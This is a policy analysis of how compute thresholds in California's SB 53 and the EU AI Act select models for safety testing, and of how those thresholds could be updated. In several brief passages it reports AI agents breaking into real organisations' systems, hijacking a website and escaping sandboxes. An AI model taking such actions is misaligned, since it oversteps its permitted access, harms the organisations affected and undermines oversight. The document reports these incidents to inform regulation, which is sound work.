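If a test costs $2 million and 1 model in 500 is dangerous, the regulator spends $1 billion for each dangerous model it tests. If testing always prevents the harm, it is worth the money only when a dangerous model would otherwise cause more than $1 billion in harm. If testing prevents the harm only half the time, that figure rises to $2 billion.

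Not every catastrophe that the laws describe would reach these large sums. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. At that value, preventing the 50 deaths in California's definition of catastrophic risk is worth about $650 million, which would not justify the tests in either case. Preventing a pandemic that killed 100,000 people would justify them many times over.

H must account for the chance that nobody ever misuses a dangerous model. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone uses the model to cause $20 billion in damage, H is $1 billion. H is also smaller if an attacker can download another model with the same skills.

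The value of q is easy to overestimate because several things have to go right. If a test has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of acting on the result, and the fix has a 70 per cent chance of working, q is about 50 per cent.

Screening the models first changes the calculation considerably. Take the screen from the earlier example of two-stage testing, which costs $5,000 and flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 15 per cent of harmless ones. Only about 15 per cent of the models then need the $2 million test, so the average cost falls to about $308,000 a model. If full tests lead to prevention half the time, these are the smallest harms that would justify testing:

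| Chance that a model is dangerous | Full tests for every model | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $400 million | About $70 million |
| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | About $320 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 billion | About $3.2 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the regulator's choice of models affects p at least as much as the threshold does. A model that scores well on programming and was trained by an experienced laboratory with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is probably a better candidate for testing than a translation model of the same size.

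The formula leaves out the cost of delaying useful products. It also counts the benefit to everyone, whereas a developer would consider mainly its own losses. It could therefore be in a developer's interest to skip a test that society should want.

### Graduated duties and a notification band

A tiered law increases a developer's duties in steps instead of imposing them all at one threshold. For example, a developer might have to send a short notice at 10^24 FLOP, run an inexpensive screening test at 10^25 and run full tests at 10^26. A model just below the top threshold would still have been screened. The smaller steps also weaken the incentive to stop just below a threshold, as they do in European chemical law.

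SB 53 has two tiers, but they depend on the company's revenue. Even OpenAI, with revenue far above $500 million, does not have to publish a report on a new model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener told a committee that late amendments had limited the bill's requirements to models above 10^26 FLOP.

A tiered system can fail if the requirements for its middle tiers are too weak, as they were for Silicon Valley Bank. More tiers also give developers more thresholds to dispute.

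A notification band is the least demanding tier, because the developer only has to tell the regulator that the model exists. The notice could include the training compute and how the developer counted it, any specialised data on biology or hacking, the results of tests the developer has already run, and whether it plans to release the weights. A developer that already tracks its compute could probably complete the notice in a few days.

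A small office could read all the notices. Going by the estimates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an American band between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would have contained about 28 publicly available models in April 2025 and would contain roughly 84 by the end of 2028. Testing all 84 at $2 million each would cost $168 million.

The EU has part of such a system, since officials can ask for the compute records of many models below 10^25 FLOP. But developers don't have to notify the Commission of those models, so officials must first learn about them some other way.

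A notification band doesn't cover models below its lower limit. Training a biological design tool can take less than a thousandth of the compute at which this American band begins, so such a tool would need a separate rule based on its training data. A notice also improves safety only if the regulator has the staff to read it and the power to act on it.

### How designation works in the EU

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A designated model has the same testing duties as one above the threshold.

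The Commission can start the process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert before anything has gone wrong, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons, and the Commission then decides what to do. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from the developer.

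The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months to ask again. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though a challenge doesn't automatically suspend its duties. Six months may be most of a model's commercial life, so a mistaken designation could be hard to reverse while the model is still commercially useful.

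It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires it to publish and maintain an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there.

Designation works well for a model that is unusually capable for its compute, such as one that a small company has distilled from a much stronger model, but poorly for dangerous capabilities that have spread from the best models to weaker ones. Suppose the best models of 2026 can find serious flaws in widely used software, and in 2028 a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can do the same. The 2028 model will be as dangerous as the 2026 models were, but its capabilities will not match those of the best models of 2028. The Commission could still designate it for its impact if it had enough users, but a model can be dangerous even with very few users.

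The Commission also can't designate a model that does only one thing, because these articles cover only general-purpose models. Each designation takes evidence and staff time and may end in court, as American regulators found when they designated non-bank companies.

### Incidents as a trigger

A law could instead require full testing of any model involved in a serious incident, whatever its training compute. Regulators would not have to predict which models are dangerous. The law would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to list, as happened with the ammonium nitrate that exploded in West, Texas.

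The drawback is that something has to go wrong first. The law can reduce this problem by counting near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also require reports of unexpected events that show either advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking or a failure of the developer's safety measures. They want a regulator to be able to adjust the list, because a type of incident becomes less informative once everyone understands it.

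Critics argue that developers should not need proof of deception or increased risk before they have to report an incident, because the report is meant to supply the information needed to judge those things. The existing reports also contain little more than the date and a brief summary. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that incident reports help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge, which makes the narrow definition of a reportable incident look like an oversight. The Office of Emergency Services partly disagrees, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

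An incident trigger also depends on somebody noticing the incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, a company representative told the August hearing. The models had been connected to the internet by mistake and apparently treated the real systems as part of the test. Anthropic might not have found these cases without that review. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

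If incidents trigger expensive tests, developers have a reason to monitor their models less closely. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that require reporting only when a company has done a risk assessment, and they recommend minimum standards so that companies can't avoid the duty by doing less. For models below the line, developers could be required to keep logs and check them for unauthorised access to outside systems. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine reports or submit them anonymously. This would give companies less reason to hide incidents, but a regulator couldn't order tests without knowing which model was involved.

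Investigators may not get enough information even when a company cooperates. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face case with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only 18 days, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An incident trigger would therefore need to come with the power to demand records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

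### Random checks of smaller models

Regulators could also test a random sample of the models below the line. If a notification band contains 80 models and officials test 8 of them a year at $2 million each, the programme costs $16 million a year. Each model has a 10 per cent chance of being tested that year, which gives its developer some reason to look for problems before officials do.

Random checks are a weak way to find rare dangers, because officials who tested a random 10 per cent of these models would miss a given dangerous one nine times out of ten. They could improve the odds by choosing half the sample at random and the other half from models with warning signs, such as high scores on hacking tests or training on data about pathogens.

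The random half would still be useful because it shows whether the threshold is in roughly the right place. If officials test 30 randomly chosen models and find that 3 are dangerous, the threshold is clearly too high. Finding none is less informative, because as many as 1 in 10 could still be dangerous by the usual 95 per cent standard. To show that the rate was below 1 in 500, they would have to test about 1,500 models without finding a dangerous one, at a cost of $3 billion. Regulators will therefore have to estimate small risks mostly by judgement.

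### Variants of a covered model

Developers release many versions of a model, such as smaller ones for phones, faster ones for programmers and ones tuned for particular industries. A law could cover every version a developer makes from a covered model, including distilled models with little training compute of their own. This would close a large gap, because a version may inherit the abilities that made the original worth testing.

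Fully testing every variant would be excessive. If a developer makes 20 variants a year from one covered model, testing them all at $2 million each would cost $40 million. The developer could instead compare each variant with the original in a $50,000 test of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and fully test only those that are more dangerous on some measure. If two of the 20 need full tests, the total, including the comparisons, is $5 million. European chemical law similarly accepts data on closely related substances.

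The comparison should include versions that a developer uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, the agents ran without the filters that protect the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For safety purposes, a model without its safeguards is a different product, even with the same training compute.

Applying this rule to variants made by other companies is harder to justify. Most of these companies make small changes for ordinary commercial reasons, and many couldn't afford even the shorter test. A narrower duty could apply to anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and distributes it, though some of those people will be anonymous or abroad. A rule about variants also doesn't cover a dangerous model that a developer built independently.

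### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these remedies assume that the developer still controls the model. If officials find a problem in a closed model, its developer can add filters, restrict who may use it or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Gleason, a cybersecurity specialist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the August hearing that such a developer also can't see how people use the model.

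In the formula, releasing the weights sharply reduces q for any later test. Suppose each test costs $2 million and 1 model in 500 in the group is dangerous. If a test has a 50 per cent chance of leading to prevention before release and a 5 per cent chance after, the harm needed to justify testing rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. A later test may still help defenders prepare, for example by telling software makers which flaws to fix first. But designation, spot checks and incident triggers are much less useful after release. An emergency shutdown order, which California's review recommends, would not reach copies on other people's computers.

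Developers of open-weight models just below the line should therefore have to notify the regulator before release, then wait a short period during which officials can order a screen. American makers of new low-volume chemicals already face a similar wait. The screen would have to test the model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. For a closed model, notifying the regulator at release would usually be enough.

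This puts a heavier burden on open models, which have advantages over closed ones. Gleason pointed out that an electric utility can run an open model on its own machines without sending out data that regulations forbid it to share. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it turned to a Chinese open-weight model because guardrails stopped the leading closed models from processing the attack data.

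The rule would also be hard to enforce abroad. Gleason said that four of the five leading open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories, and a developer with no business in California or the EU can publish its weights without notifying anyone there. If a comparable model is already available to download, delaying a domestic one prevents little harm. Wiener himself said that "the genie is out of the bottle" for the many open models already released. The waiting period is most useful when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, so officials should be able to waive it quickly for models that clearly add nothing new.

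## How can a threshold be kept up to date?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Developers spend more on training every year and chips get cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a dangerous ability needs, so more of the models that have it fall below the threshold. By 2028, a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might require full tests of a customer-service model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but not of a skilled hacking model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

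Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exempt the customer-service model, along with any hacking models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover the hacking model but also many more harmless ones. Before choosing a way to update the threshold, lawmakers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about needless tests or missed models.

### How many models will cross the line

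Two researchers forecast the first kind of drift in April 2025, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train the models they release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, when about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Running the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions gave these median forecasts:

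| Models | End of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, all years so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, that year only | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

The last row looks far smaller than the others partly because it counts only one year's releases. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would cross 10^25 in 2028, and about 34 would cross 10^26. Those are the fairest figures to compare with the last row's 15.

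This growth matters because regulators have few staff. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they only examined new models, they could spend about nine months of one person's time on each of 48 models, or more than two years on each of 15.

The forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models a year follows mostly from its assumptions. Suppose the largest training run uses 15 per cent of a year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it use 40 per cent as much compute as it does on average. If those models together use 90 per cent of the year's compute, there are 0.9 ÷ (0.15 × 0.4) = 15 of them, however much compute there is in total. If the largest run used 30 per cent, there would be seven or eight. The real count rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and had fallen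 to 11 by 2023.

The researchers tested their method against the number of models released each year from 2020 to 2023. Every count fell within their 90 per cent ranges, but they had built the method using data from the same years, which weakens this evidence. They point out that their database misses many smaller models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, the forecast includes models that nobody offers in the EU, which the EU's rules would not cover.

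Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting with investment in the largest training run, and got similar results. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with 24 in the other forecast. Its low and high scenarios were 10 and 80. By 2030, it projected 235 models, with a low of 61 and a high of 528. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is just as uncertain, with a projection of 11 in 2030, a low of 3 and a high of 56.

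Neither forecast for 2026 can be checked well yet. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks used less but can't rule out. The list stops at about the middle of 2025, so it is consistent with a forecast of 45 by the end of that year but greatly understates the current number. Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's "high-precision" label. Later counts may not be comparable with the forecasts, because Epoch AI has since made its test for a "notable" model stricter, for example by requiring 5,000 citations instead of 1,000.

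### Five ways to update a threshold

| Method | Who decides | How fast | On what data | When lobbyists can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexing | The legislature, once | On a date fixed in advance | A growth figure, which no official body publishes for AI | When legislators choose the formula |
| Relative threshold | The legislature sets the distance, then the leading developers move the line by training larger models | Within months of a larger model | The compute of the largest models, most of it secret | When legislators choose the distance |
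| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting time | Whatever the Commission considers relevant | Throughout |
| California's yearly review | The Legislature, on a department's advice | A year or more | Public submissions and the department's own research | Twice, at the department and in the Legislature |
| Expiry date | The legislature | By the deadline | Whatever legislators consider | Mostly just before the deadline |

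### Automatic indexing

Bank and merger regulators can tie a threshold to prices or national income because government statisticians publish those figures. Legislators writing an AI law would first have to choose between two indexes that move in opposite directions. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rose fourfold a year with the size of the largest training runs, it would reach 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If it instead halved every 12 months as algorithms improved, it would fall to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, 1/64 of the first figure.

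The rate is also hard to choose. The April 2025 forecast combined two estimates of growth in AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. Over three years, a threshold indexed at the first rate would rise 39-fold, and one indexed at the second would rise 250-fold. A legislature that wrote the wrong rate into law could do more damage in three years than one that kept the threshold fixed.

A legislature could index the threshold to measured growth in training compute rather than guess at that growth, but someone would have to collect the figures. Developers could report their total training compute confidentially to a statistical agency, as companies already do with sales and wages. Once running, indexing would be the hardest of the five methods to lobby against, because nobody would have to decide on a new threshold each year.

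### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold depends on the current leading models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes one version, in which the regulator notes the largest model in existence at the start of each three-month period. The threshold then covers any model trained during that period that is at least a tenth as large. Another version uses rank. Epoch AI, for example, calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when released.

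If the threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, one company's training run can move it a long way. At the start of 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. That February, xAI released Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 at the next update. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, used about 3.4 × 10^25. Anthropic would have had to test it in March but not in April, only because a competitor had trained a larger model.

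Developers' secrecy about compute makes a threshold even harder to keep up to date. Epoch AI's estimates of a model's compute from its benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a threshold set at a tenth of such an estimate would be wrong by the same factor. The regulator could require the leading developers to report their largest runs, but it would then have to publish the threshold so that everyone else could comply, and competitors could multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the largest run used. Rounding the threshold would partly hide that figure.

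A fixed time lag would be more predictable. For example, the law could cover any model that uses at least as much compute as the largest model of a year earlier. The threshold for December 2027 would then be the compute of the largest model in December 2026, and developers would know it a year ahead. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, a one-year lag puts the threshold at a quarter of the largest current run, and a threshold of a tenth is equivalent to a lag of about 20 months. If growth slows to twofold a year, a threshold of a tenth becomes equivalent to a lag of 40 months, so the regulator would be supervising much older kinds of model.

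### How a relative line releases dangerous models

As larger models appear, a relative threshold stops covering smaller ones, whether or not those have become safer. This keeps the regulator's workload fairly stable.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, which is 10^26 FLOP at the start. If the largest run grows fourfold each year and the compute needed for the ability halves each year, the threshold reaches the compute needed after about 13 months, at roughly 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. From then on, a developer can train a new model with the ability and stay below the threshold. After three years, the ability needs only 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is about 50 times higher, at 6.4 × 10^27. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would have covered new models with this ability for about 40 months instead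 of 13.

The law could require that a model covered at its release stay covered. A developer would then keep its duties for that model even after another developer did a larger training run, but a new model with the same abilities as an old one could still go uncovered.

A law can limit this problem by setting both a fixed threshold and a relative one, and applying whichever is lower. The threshold could then never rise above the fixed figure, but the number of models above it would grow much as in the forecasts. One way a model can currently qualify as notable under Epoch AI's test is to cost at least $1 million or 1 per cent of the most expensive model's cost, "whichever is greater". This suits a database because it keeps the list short as costs rise, but a safety law that copied the wording would still have the problem.

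### Delegated acts in the European Union

Of the procedures now in law that leave the decision to officials, the EU's is the fastest. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which changes a limited part of a law without a new legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the act but not rewrite it.

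Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms would usually be a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware a reason to raise it, so the European Commission can move it in either direction. In a published set of answers, the Commission says an update would ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", and could also add further thresholds. Because that aim is relative, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may lose its coverage even if it is still dangerous. Designation would then be the main way to bring it back.

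The Act sets no timetable for updating the compute threshold. The European Commission (2025) describes a compulsory yearly review of the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as AI for recruitment, but mentions only a power to adapt the threshold. The recital that explains the 10^25 figure calls it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time.

Most of the pressure on the EU's threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. At about the same time, industry representatives asked for 10^26 in a submission to German lawmakers, arguing that 10^25 covered models less capable than those the Act was meant to cover. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent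 AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, so the demand did not come only from companies that wanted to avoid the rules. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. This combination is awkward because a higher threshold would leave the Commission relying more on designation.

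Two months later the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. As of early December 2026 it is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft act to change it.

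The Commission has debated the threshold for at least 17 months without proposing a new one. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would have become about seven times bigger in that time. The delay may be defensible, because raising the threshold to 10^26, as industry wanted in 2025, would have exempted almost every model then covered. Only two of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate are above that level. But the delay shows that a quick legal procedure doesn't produce quick updates if the officials in charge are free to wait.

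### California's yearly review

California's procedure has a timetable but gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The duty has no end date, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's page for tracking these reports. The state had not filed the first report by August.

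Earlier versions of California's plans would have let officials make the updates themselves. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the scope by regulation. SB 53 at first gave the Attorney General a similar power, but legislators replaced it in September 2025 with the department's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same round of concessions raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's opponents included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, though the analysis doesn't show who asked for which change.

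A reasonable argument for the substitution is that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers, especially when the official who would otherwise decide also enforces it. But it makes updates slower. If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and the Legislature passes an ordinary bill that autumn, the new definition takes effect in January 2028. Legislators can make it take effect sooner only with a two-thirds vote. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a generally favourable commentary from a libertarian think tank, doubts whether the department can persuade the Legislature at all.

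The statute tells the department what to consider. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must take account of similar thresholds elsewhere and adopt any definition in federal law that is consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its 10^26 line, for example, the department would have a strong reason to recommend keeping that figure. It must also listen to academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and judge each definition by three practical tests:

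- Early determination: can a developer tell before training or releasing a model whether the law will cover it?
- Simplicity: how complicated is it to work out who and what is covered?
- Outside verification: can someone other than the developer check the answer?

A fixed compute threshold does better on the first two tests, especially compared with a factor-of-ten rule, under which a developer's status could depend on a competitor's next model. A public benchmark does better on outside verification, since anyone with access to the model can rerun the benchmark. The statute contains no rule for weighing the tests against each other.

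It does say that the department should make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as the largest models grow. But the committee's analysis says that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient, which is a reason to lower it. According to the analysis, the department could also recommend criteria based on capabilities. This follows the advice of the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value.

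The California Department of Technology collected public comments until 1 June 2026, seven months before its report is due and more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. It reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, which would make the lobbying visible. The governor's separate November recommendations address many of the same issues, so legislators may have to reconcile two sets of official advice in January.

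### Expiry dates

A legislature can also force itself to reconsider a threshold by making it expire. If the 10^26 threshold in a state law expired after three years, legislators would have to renew it, change it or go without one. This guards against the kind of neglect that left the American cash-reporting threshold at $10,000 for more than fifty years.

The danger is that the rule lapses because nobody renews it in time. The United States had a security programme for chemical plants that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 hazardous substances. Its legal authority expired in July 2023, and federal inspectors lost the power to enter the plants. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate.

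The rule that applies after a threshold expires matters more than the expiry date. If the testing duties lapse, companies that dislike them only have to delay a vote. If a lower threshold takes effect automatically, those companies have a reason to negotiate, but safety advocates might prefer delay. A legislature could give both sides a reason to agree on a new threshold by choosing a default that neither wants, such as 10^25 floating-point operations with light duties for small companies.

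Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This gives them a chance to end that power in 2029, but the renewal doesn't require anyone to review the 10^25 FLOP threshold.
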